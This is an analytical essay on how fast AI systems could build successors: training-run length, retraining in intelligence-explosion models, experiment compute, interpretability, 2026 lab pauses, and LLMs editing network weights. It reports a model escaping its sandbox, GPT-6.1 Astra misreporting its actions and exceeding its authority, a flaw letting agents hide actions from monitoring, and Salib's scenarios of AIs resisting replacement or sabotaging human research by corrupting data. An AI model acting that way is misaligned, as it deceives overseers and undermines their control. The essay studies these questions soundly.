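Training time for leading language models has grown by about 1.4× a year, according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 models released since 2020. This can't continue for long, because a developer who starts later can use better algorithms and chips and overtake a run that takes too long. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, expected this to keep runs under 14 or 15 months. Epoch AI's newer estimate of the limit is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2, and the trend would reach it around May 2027.

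A simple calculation gives the same central figure. Suppose a developer wants the best model by a fixed date and can't change the algorithms or chips once the run begins. If these together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L ends with effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and chips 1.35× for the same money, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 and L ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A two-year run would have less than half as much effective compute as an 8.6-month run. A three-month run would have about two thirds as much, so a developer loses fairly little by keeping runs short.

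The best length for a training run also depends on the speed of research. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the formula would give a best length of about a month.

The gap between new models is usually longer than a training run. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, Gemini 1.0 Ultra came 20 months after PaLM, and Llama 3.1 came a year after Llama 2. More recently, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came only five months after Claude Opus 4.5. Shorter gaps don't necessarily mean faster training, though, because a new release may reuse much of an older model.

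### What a laboratory has to train again

Training from scratch starts with random weights. Developers normally have to do this after changing the architecture substantially, because the old weights no longer fit. Continued training starts from the existing weights and adds more general data, which preserves the earlier training but mostly keeps the old design. Post-training teaches a finished base model to follow instructions or solve problems, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT and DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

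One base model can therefore support several products. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, suggest that some commercial models never released to the public came from a small amount of extra training on the same base as public ones. Epoch AI's figures on run length exclude models fine-tuned from an existing base, so they are of little use for estimating how quickly a laboratory can make this kind of update.

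Post-training can also be slow. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its own attempts at each problem, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training typically achieves 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak speed, and that reinforcement learning achieves less.

### One software doubling spent on faster training

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson estimated how much retraining would slow progress once AI did all AI research. He measured progress in software doublings, each of which means AI software achieves twice as much with the same hardware.

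Let N be the number of software doublings it takes for the pace of progress to double. A small N means that progress accelerates quickly. Davidson's rough estimate, ignoring retraining, was 5, but he thought it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. His argument for adding retraining goes as follows:

1. Each cycle has two steps. AI researchers improve the software, and then the laboratory trains a new model with it.
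2. After N doublings, the researchers complete the first step in half the time. Training still takes as long as before, so the whole cycle takes more than half the original time.
3. An improvement that doubles training efficiency can produce a better model with the same compute or an equally good one with half the compute. On the same chips, half the compute takes half the time.
4. If the laboratory spends one doubling on shorter training, both steps take half as long. The pace of progress therefore doubles after N + 1 software doublings.

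Suppose research takes 12 months and training takes 3, for a total of 15. With N = 5, five doublings cut research to 6 months, but training still takes 3, so the total is 9. A sixth doubling cuts training to 1.5 months and the total to 7.5, which is half the original.

Retraining increases N, the number of software doublings needed to double the pace of progress. It raises N from 5 to 6, a 20 per cent increase, or from 1 to 2, a 100 per cent increase. The effect on the pace builds up over time. Thirty software doublings would make progress 64 times faster with N = 5 and 32 times faster with N = 6. Six software doublings would make it 64 times faster with N = 1 but only 8 times faster with N = 2.

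Retraining therefore matters most in what would otherwise be the most extreme scenarios. Under these assumptions it can't stop the acceleration, because if N is finite, so is N + 1.

### How a model can reach infinity in a few months

Davidson also estimated how long AI capability would take to become infinite. The infinity is a property of the equations, not a forecast. If N is 5, each software doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the total is 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … months, which never exceeds about 7.7 months however many doublings there are. If N is 6, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, and the limit rises by 19 per cent to 9.2 months.

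Davidson acknowledges that real progress would reach some other limit before it became infinite. The time to infinity is still useful for comparing scenarios because nearly all of the growth happens shortly before the end.

He calculated this time in a spreadsheet with a toy model. The model begins when a laboratory finishes training the first AI able to do all AI research. The training run took 100 days and 10²⁹ operations, nearly 300 times as many as Grok 3's. The laboratory then uses the same chips to improve the AI. In the version without retraining, all the chips do research, and each discovery immediately makes the AI more productive. In the version with retraining, half the chips do research and the other half keep training the AI with the latest algorithms.

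The AI's productivity rises in proportion to its total effective training compute, which changes slowly because it includes the original run. By day 60 in Davidson's example, the algorithms are four times as efficient, but half the chips have done only as much raw computation as the first run did in 30 days. The total is only 1.6 times its starting value. According to the note's table, it reaches 2.5 times by day 100 and 13 times by day 200, although the accompanying text gives the last figure as 100 times.

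The next table shows how many months the toy model takes to reach infinity. At the start, software improves about ten times as fast as it did in 2025.

| N | Without retraining | With retraining after a 100-day run | With retraining after a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With N = 3, retraining more than triples the time after a 100-day run and doubles it after a 30-day run. Davidson concluded that the process is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

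### Why the two calculations disagree

The N + 1 rule predicts a much smaller delay. Raising N from 3 to 4 increases the total time by about 30 per cent if the first doubling takes equally long.

Davidson attributes the difference to the length of the first run. The toy model assumes that training still takes 100 days when software is improving ten times as fast. Under the N + 1 rule, training time halves whenever the pace doubles, so a tenfold increase in pace would have cut a 100-day run to 10 days. He therefore expects the toy model to be more accurate if AI takes over research suddenly, and the rule to be more accurate if it takes over gradually.

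A laboratory would have good reason to shorten its training runs in advance, because the formula for the best run length gives about a month when algorithmic progress is ten times its old rate. This makes the 30-day results more plausible than the 100-day ones. Some of the remaining delay may not come from training time, because in the note's description of the two versions, retraining takes half the chips away from research, which would slow progress even if training were instantaneous.

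In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put the N + 1 rule into a larger simulation. They varied how much AI initially speeds up research, how quickly improvements become harder to find, and how far software is from its limits. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57 per cent with retraining and 56 per cent without. For at least ten years of progress, the chance was 19 per cent with retraining and 17 per cent without.

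Surprisingly, retraining makes rapid progress slightly more likely in the simulation. This is because progress slows in many cases, and the rule makes it slow more gently, since a laboratory has time for longer and better training runs when research is slow. The differences are too small to mean much in such a rough model. The simulation also includes training time in its estimate of the initial pace, so these results show only that retraining has little effect on how the pace changes afterwards.

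### Whether more chips can keep shortening the run

The N + 1 rule assumes that a laboratory can divide training among its chips well enough that a run needing half the compute takes half the time. This becomes difficult beyond a certain point because each step of gradient descent starts from the weights that the previous step produced. A laboratory can use more chips to process more examples per step, but once gradient noise is low, extra examples improve the step very little.

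If a training run needs 200,000 steps and no step can take less than two seconds, the run will take at least 4.6 days, however many chips the laboratory has. To shorten it further, researchers would have to find a method that needs fewer steps or makes each one faster.

Past growth is encouraging but doesn't test this directly. Operations per day rose almost 190-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 3, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that developers trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters. But total compute per run rose more than 1,000-fold over the same period, so there was far more work to divide among the chips. Keeping many chips busy for three months on a very large training run is easier than finishing a run of fixed size in three days.

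A minimum training time would also prevent AI progress from reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". If the generation time starts at one month and keeps halving, any number of generations fits into two months, but if it is always at least a week, no more than 52 fit into a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential. If successive generations improved AI by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the total improvement over the five would be a factor of 32,768. Ord argues that this kind of growth has received too little attention, and that reaching infinity in a finite time is harder than recent economic models suggest.

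### Whether research has to wait for training

In Davidson's rule, training follows research, although he notes that the two overlap in practice. A lab that spends 12 months on research and then 3 on training produces a model every 15 months. If its researchers start on the next model as soon as training begins, it can produce one every 12 months.

Overlapping the two shortens the interval between models, but each discovery still takes time to benefit the AI that does the research. The old model has to do the research during the three months of training, and anything it discovers then has to wait for a later run unless the developer can add it partway through. Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly bought chips during a run, but changing the architecture halfway is much harder.

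Feedback from users is especially hard to get early. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described a cycle in which people use a released model, their experience improves the data for the next round, and the company trains a new model. He called the basic version serial because it involves one big run at a time, and placed it near the slow end of his scale.

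### Whether improvements need a new training run

Many improvements don't need a new training run. A laboratory can write better prompts, give the AI better tools, store the weights with fewer digits or reuse earlier calculations. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved without any change to its language model's weights. A system that relied only on improvements that don't need training would come closer to the 5 months that the toy model gives for N = 3 without retraining.

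It is less certain that these changes could sustain an acceleration. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. They estimate that r is about 1 to 2 even if AI only becomes cheaper to run and no more capable.

That estimate begins with computer vision, where one doubling of research effort made training efficiency double about 1.4 times. Davidson and Houlden reduce the figure because a model that is Z times smaller needs Z times less compute to run but Z² times less to train. They then raise it to allow for methods such as pruning and caching. Because the estimate includes gains from smaller models, which someone would have to train, it doesn't show that an AI could accelerate without new training.

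*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive evidence that r is above 1 but warns that the estimates rely on weak data and misspecified models. It recommends targeted experiments as the best way to improve the estimates.

The toy model also makes an optimistic assumption about the training it does include. Its AI continues to learn without losing any earlier training, whereas a new architecture would normally have to be trained from scratch. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil built a version in which every new model starts from scratch, but doesn't give its results.

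On the toy model's figures, half the chips would need 200 days to repeat the original 100-day training run, or 50 days with algorithms four times as efficient. If the laboratory waited until day 60 for those algorithms and then began training a new AI, the new AI would only match the original on day 110. With continued training, the existing AI would already have 2.5 times the original's effective compute by day 100.

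### Compute for experiments

Before a laboratory trains a successor, it has to work out the training recipe, which takes more compute than the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, other research and unreleased models.

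| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, come from their stock market listing documents, combined with estimates of training costs. All three shares are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

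Denain and Wu suggest that companies trailing the leaders could spend less on experiments, since they can learn which ideas work from publications, rumours and the outputs of leading models. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's does not. A frontier laboratory can't copy methods that nobody has found yet, so AI systems designing their own successors there would have to run their own experiments.

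How much limited compute slows the arrival of successors depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's model, research input is proportional to L^α × C^(1−α), where L is research labour and C is the compute for experiments. When AI does the research, L grows with every improvement in software, but C is held fixed. If α is 1, experiments don't matter. If α is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as much labour to double its research input.

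Each software doubling then multiplies the time needed for the next by 2^(β − λα). Here β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and λ measures how much researchers lose by working in parallel, for example by duplicating one another's work. Davidson and Houlden's central values are 0.25 for β, 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α. The next table keeps β and λ fixed and varies α. It also shows the initial speed-up if AI replaced each researcher with 30 copies working at 30 times human speed, counted as 900 times the labour.

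| α | Initial speed-up | What happens to the pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59× | Doubles every 2.9 software doublings |
| 0.5 | 7.7× | Doubles every 20 software doublings |
| 0.4 | 5.1× | Slowly falls |

The middle row's initial speed-up is close to the median of 8× that Davidson and Houlden use, but its N of 20 is far above the rough median of 5 they give elsewhere in the paper. If 20 is right, retraining adds only 5 per cent to the number of doublings, and the shortage of compute for experiments slows progress much more than retraining does.

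This model may still underestimate the shortage. In it, enough extra labour can make up for any lack of chips, but some changes to the recipe need a large trial, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had needed to test every promising idea near full size, its other $4.5 billion would have paid for only about nine trials, each costing as much as all its final runs for 2024.

The limit may be less severe for several reasons. About 900 trials would be possible if each used a hundredth as much compute, and better researchers could choose them more carefully, catch faulty code before it wastes a run and stop failing experiments early. A better understanding of networks can also help, as the small test based on induction heads did for the designers of H3. More efficient training reduces the compute each experiment needs, though this helps less if experiments have to grow along with the models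 they are meant to predict.

Laboratories are also buying more compute, a factor Davidson and Houlden deliberately leave out. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to build it. On the current trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

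Final runs may also take a growing share of a laboratory's compute. Epoch AI puts the recent growth of OpenAI's total compute at about 2.2× a year, while the compute for leading training runs has grown about 5× a year. If both rates continued and applied to the same measure of compute, a final run's share of a laboratory's yearly total would rise from a tenth to about half in two years. The laboratory would then have to do fewer experiments or let its training runs grow more slowly.

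Successors that surpass human experts would need better data too. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI would have to produce this data itself, because people could no longer supply good enough examples, and predicts that this would slow progress without stopping it. Generating and checking the data would use chips that the laboratory also needs for experiments and training.

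## 2024 to 2026: whether developers hold back a successor they cannot read

A laboratory with enough chips and data for a better model may still decide not to train or release it, because nobody can tell from its weights what it will try to do. An AI system that could build its own successor might hesitate for the same reason.

### Why an AI might not want a successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor, disputes the usual assumption in writing on AI risk that a capable AI with goals of its own would improve itself as soon as it could. Writers have assumed this because greater ability helps with almost any goal, but Salib argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that made it for the same reasons that it threatens people. If the new AI's aims differ from the original's, it may compete for resources, or destroy the original to stop it from interfering.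 The original would therefore need to solve the alignment problem of getting a system to pursue the aims its maker intends.

An AI can copy its training objective exactly because the objective is readable code, which seems to give it an advantage over people here, but an objective usually rewards a system only for what that system does. If an AI is rewarded for the number of paper clips it makes, a successor with a copy of that objective will be rewarded only for the paper clips the successor makes, and the two will compete for metal.

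The two systems might have different aims even if they share an objective that lets each benefit from the other's work, because training can teach a system to pursue something that merely accompanies the reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and there were always more chests than keys. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

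An AI trained to make paper clips might have learned to value bending metal. A successor trained on the same objective might discover that casting is faster and learn to value casting instead. The successor would score better on the objective but fail by the original AI's aims.

The original would therefore have to pass on the aims it had learned. Salib points out that these are spread across billions of weights that nobody can read, so the AI would have to interpret those weights first. An AI can train a more capable successor without interpretability, but on this argument it can't be confident that the successor will share its aims. Continuing its own training carries the same risk. A backup would help only if someone else decided when to restore it, because the changed version would prefer its new aims.

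An AI's response to this risk depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognizing the risk, and aligning a successor with itself. The table combines two of Salib's six orders because they lead to the same result.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people if this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognize, align | Improves for a while, then pauses | Moderate |
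| Improve, align, recognize | Improves without pausing | High |
| Recognize, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognize, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers the third order by far the most likely. Most people can follow the argument about risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment, so he expects AI to gain the abilities in that order. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". The last order would be likely only if alignment were easier than improving AI. In that case, he argues, people can be expected to solve alignment soon, since they can already improve AI.

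### Why it might go ahead anyway

Salib assumes that an AI protects its current aims. Some trained systems may have no strong long-term aims, or not mind if their aims change. Selection could also favor less cautious systems. If nine out of ten systems decline to build a successor and the tenth builds one, the next generation will come from the tenth.

Even an AI that protects its aims might build a successor it cannot read if waiting is also dangerous. Salib notes that people tend to stop running obsolete models. Suppose an AI expects a 90 per cent chance that people will replace it with a model that doesn't share its aims. If a successor it builds itself has a 30 per cent chance of sharing them, building one is the better choice, other things being equal.

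An AI might also choose improvements that do not change its learned aims, such as better tools, faster chips or short-lived copies of itself. Salib accepts that faster hardware carries relatively little risk but considers it a limited improvement. He is more doubtful about copies. If an AI values only the metal it bends itself, an exact copy is another competitor, although deleting each copy after a single task would reduce the danger.

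The AI might also solve the alignment problem. The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests two ways in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* An AI might become able to understand and edit its own weights, or it might design a more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. Either could remove the obstacle that Salib describes, but an AI that stopped at human ability would have to do it with only that ability.

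Progress on alignment may not have to wait until AI can do all AI research. Anthropic's agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which is close to the problem an AI would face with its successor. But a solution wouldn't necessarily protect people, because an AI whose aims were already harmful could use it to pass those aims on.

At present, the most important reply is that AI systems help build successors because people tell them to. Salib's argument excludes systems that people use as tools for improving AI, although he considers them a serious danger. This exclusion covers much of the current work on successors, because developers set the priorities and decide what to train. His prediction of a plateau therefore has little bearing on the current pace of AI improvement, and it isn't refuted by Claude writing most of Anthropic's new code.

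The argument would become more relevant if AI systems gained aims of their own and more freedom to act on them. Salib suggests that a few such systems might cooperate to slow human research, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs. They might coordinate by showing one another their code, but he acknowledges that reading it could also be a hard interpretability problem. Unreadable weights would make it harder for the systems to trust one another and for people to find out what the systems intended.

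### Amodei's case for looking inside first

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that it is "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work. He wanted developers to be able to scan a model, as with an MRI, for problems such as deception and power-seeking, correct them with further training, and scan it again.

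Amodei expected interpretability to reach this point within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), but thought extremely capable AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic had found just over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which would be at most about 3 per cent of the total.

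Amodei argued for looking inside models mainly because behavioural tests are unreliable for detecting deception, since a deceptive model might behave well whenever it is tested. Interpretability could provide an independent check. To keep it independent, he advised developers not to train models to pass interpretability scans, and not to consult the scans too often during one production run.

This advice limits how much time a scan could save. Suppose a scan misses a particular flaw 10 per cent of the time, and a developer keeps retraining a model without removing the flaw. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. A developer in a hurry could therefore end up with a flawed model that passes the scan.

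By 2025 Anthropic had tried its methods in an exercise where one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability. The later test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is stronger evidence that examining a model's internals can change a safety assessment, because the model misbehaved only once researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested. The test also suggests that interpretability may help with decisions about a successor long before anyone can explain the whole model.

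Amodei doubted that companies would slow down to address such risks, and compared resisting the market to stopping a freight train "with your toe". He thought the most convincing evidence of danger would probably come from interpretability. Companies did slow down in 2026, but mostly because of what their models had done.

### What caused the delays of 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in the summer of 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* reports that OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the model involved in the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Better interpretability might have revealed beforehand that the model was likely to ignore the limits of its task, but it would have done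 less to shorten the pause, because OpenAI still had to make its systems more secure.

The next pause came in September, when a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

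Interpretability would probably have saved little of that time, because reading a model's weights doesn't reveal a mistake in the computer network around it. A developer that could show a model would never try to leave its environment might be willing to resume before fixing every flaw. But it would need to be very confident in its explanation of the model, and the flaws would still be worth fixing.

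GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of a developer holding back a successor because of its behavior. OpenAI planned to release it in October but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and that it tended to exceed its authority without checking back. It was also less likely to stop before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on how hard it is to balance this persistence against staying within permitted limits.

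OpenAI did not yet know why the model had become worse in these respects. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would look for the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. It would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so it would not have to repeat the longest part of training.

Better interpretability seems more likely to have shortened this delay than any other in 2026. If the false reports and the excess persistence had a common cause inside the model, researchers who found it could learn which training examples or rewards to change. They could also check whether retraining had removed the cause or only hidden it. But they might find the cause without reading any weights, by training several versions of the model with different rewards and comparing them. Nor can researchers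 use interpretability to determine how persistent an agent should be, since that is partly a product decision.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would push back the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the delay gave the company six more weeks, and that Amodei called it a precaution, not a response to a particular risk. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. It planned to use the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment work, and to set up computing systems that would better protect its weights from theft.

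In the same essay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted it to slow down. Better interpretability might have sped up the alignment work, but it would not have prevented theft of the weights, so at least some of the delay did not depend on whether anyone could read the weights.

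### Going ahead on the strength of tests

These companies hold back a successor mainly when it behaves badly or when they doubt they can contain it, and they do not wait until they can explain it. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of behavioural tests, then resumed training in October after security tests and repairs. Scripps News notes that Anthropic, too, had continued to release new models in the months before its November announcement.

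Because developers rely on tests, being unable to read a model's weights holds them back less, but this approach leaves gaps. The Straits Times reports that in a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found a weakness that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though the two organizations had not verified this. If developers stopped trusting their tests and monitoring, they might wait much longer for a better way to check a model.

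The delays so far are short compared with a training run of about three months. If effective compute grows 15-fold each year, as estimated earlier, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 in six weeks and about 1.08 in 11 days. These figures probably overstate the progress lost to a delay, because research can continue while a training run is on hold.

Delaying a public release may slow the successor route even less, since a company can use an unreleased model for its own research. Anthropic addressed this in November with a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help to research future ones. If the wait adds to each cycle, it would lengthen a five-month cycle by about 9 per cent and a one-month cycle by nearly half.

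The wait would also cap the process at about 26 generations a year, however fast training became. If the wait is mainly meant to give people time to check each model, interpretability could eventually shorten it. A reliable check that took two days would raise the cap to about 180 generations a year, so being able to read a successor might affect the pace far more in a very fast cycle than it did in 2026.

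## November 2026: language models edit the weights of smaller networks

Interpretability researchers usually study a network by running it and recording its activity. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT instead gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked it to say what the networks did, repair them or write new ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* dates the work to 2 November and reports that the team published complete logs.

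The claims first appeared in a blog post, and other researchers tested them the same month in preprints and working notes. None of this work has passed peer review, and many of the results come from a single editing session.

### What Astra could see and do

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes the original set-up in detail and repeats the study with Claude Opus 5.5. For the smallest networks, Astra received a question in plain language and the weights as text, with one line of numbers for each input unit. One of these networks controlled a simulated car that drove into a ramp and stalled. Astra changed 3.5 per cent of the network's 171,664 weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

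A language model has too many weights to print. Kundu found that even the most compact text format needs about 2.6 tokens (word pieces) per weight. At that rate, the 752 million language-model weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen team, would take about 2 billion tokens. Astra therefore worked on Qwen through a Python session, where it could calculate with the weights and change them.

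Takehi and colleagues also limited how often Astra could run Qwen. They counted each run as one forward pass, but a run covered a batch of practice problems, 64 on average, and writing one answer takes an ordinary forward pass for every token. A budget of 50 therefore allowed about 3,200 practice problems. *Self-WSP* (2026), a study of models that edit themselves, notes that these problems came from the training questions and that Astra never saw the test sets used for the final scores. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

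### One direction in two layers

In its thinking mode, Qwen writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often repeats phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, 93 per cent of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

Astra traced the repetition to a single direction in the model's activity, which the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 both write. The formula for removing a direction u from the output of a matrix W is

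W′ = W − uuᵀW

This is the low-rank edit described earlier, with α set to 1. If u is (1, 0), an output of (3, 3) becomes (0, 3).

Astra's edit was stronger than this. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the edited weights with the originals and found that Astra had applied

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

to 64 columns of each matrix. The edit multiplies whatever those columns write along u by 1 − 6 = −5, so an output of (3, 3) would become (−15, 3). Each matrix has 3,584 columns, and the reversed signal probably cancels much of what the other columns and layers contribute. Syed measured how closely the model's activity pointed along u during loops, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction. The edit lowered this from 0.21 to 0.07 at layer 15 and from 0.24 to 0.10 at layer 19. Astra therefore did remove most of the direction from the model's activity, although it reversed the signal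 in the columns it changed.

Each column has 1,024 numbers, so the edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model. Qwen's score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent on MATH-500, from 13.8 to 67.1 per cent on GSM8K (a test of school mathematics), and from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent on IFEval (a test of whether a model follows instructions).

### Why this was mostly a repair

After the edit, the share of MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit fell from 93 to 33 per cent. In Kundu's test, every answer that the unedited model finished was right, so its score depended almost entirely on how often it finished. Those answers were probably to easier problems, because edited models finished many more answers and got only 77 to 85 per cent of them right.

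Takehi and colleagues also let Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that reaches its token limit on only 8.5 per cent of answers. Gemma scored 6.8 per cent on MATH-500 before editing and between 7.0 and 7.7 per cent afterwards. According to the iXBT article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), the team's explanation is that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could correct.

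Qwen can also avoid most of the loops without any edit if thinking is switched off, which Kundu notes is the default. Syed found that the unedited model scores 41.0 per cent on MATH-500 in that mode. The model with Astra's edit scored 37.2 per cent, so the edit did not make it better at mathematics with thinking off.

The low starting score also depends on temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. In early tests by Kundu, the unedited model scored 19.6 per cent in thinking mode at a temperature of 1.0, but 7.8 per cent at 0.6. Takehi and colleagues had a good reason to use 0.6, which Qwen's makers recommend for reasoning tests. But a fault that changes this much with the settings is easier to work around than a lack of ability.

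### Claude repairs the same model differently

Kundu gave Claude the same model, tests and budgets, and fixed the grading rules before the first session. The table shows the scores on MATH-500 and the share of answers that reached the limit.

| Practice budget | Score after Astra's edit | At the limit | Score after Claude's edit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 93.0% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
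| 10 batches | 12.3% | 87.2% | 51.4% | 39.1% |
| 25 batches | 14.1% | 86.4% | 55.2% | 28.8% |
| 50 batches | 48.1% | 33.1% | 58.1% | 32.7% |

Claude did better with every budget, but each result comes from a single session. Claude's practice tool also reported the average activity in each layer for answers that finished and answers that didn't, information that Astra may not have had. Gemma did not improve, as in the original study. Its score fell from 9.2 to 8.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

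Claude's edits changed the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. They made the word "Wait" less likely and the marker that ends the reasoning more likely, but did not change the direction that Astra found. With 50 batches, Claude needed to change only 6,144 weights.

Claude also multiplied all the scores by 0.6 or 0.68, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. At a temperature of 0.6, a token that scores 3 points more than another is about 148 times as likely (e^(3/0.6)). Multiplying the scores by 0.6 shrinks the gap to 1.8 points and the ratio to about 20 (e^(1.8/0.6)). The model then breaks out of exact repetition more often.

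Kundu tested the multiplication on its own to see how much it contributed. Qwen scored 20.9 to 22.1 per cent on MATH-500, achieving about a third of the total gain, and kept nearly all of the improvement on IFEval. A user could get much the same result by changing the sampling settings. The changes to "Wait" and the end marker added another 29 to 37 points on MATH-500.

Claude considered removing an internal direction, as Astra had done, but decided against it because the difference in activity between looping and finished answers also reflected ordinary reasoning and the difficulty of the problems. This objection is sensible and shows some understanding of what the measurements could mean. But Claude's own edits required little knowledge of the network's interior, because it could see the model repeating "Wait" and the weights that affect that word's score are easy to find.

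*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) kept the token embeddings, final normalization step and output layer fixed, which ruled out Claude's main edits. Its editor also had 50 practice runs. According to Syed, one of the editor's edits changed only 1,023 weights and raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 29.45 points.

### A few minutes of gradient descent

Since the editors worked without gradients, it is natural to ask how well ordinary training would have done with equally small changes. Syed tested this as follows:

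1. Qwen answered mathematics problems from a training set with thinking switched off, and a program kept 7,111 correct answers.
2. The program rewrote these as examples of thinking that ends properly and gives an answer.
3. It calculated the slope of the error for each weight in the main matrices and selected the weights with the steepest slopes.
4. Gradient descent trained only those weights and left the rest alone.

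With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unedited model scored 15.4 per cent in thinking mode. Training 140 weights raised the score to 39.0 per cent, and training 139,750 raised it to 45.5 per cent. Each run took between two and nine minutes on one GPU. Fifty examples were enough. Producing the full set of examples had taken another 58 minutes.

This is much faster than Astra's reported 20 hours, but Astra had to find the fault first and spent part of its session generating very long practice answers. Syed already knew that Qwen failed to finish, and designed the training examples to correct that.

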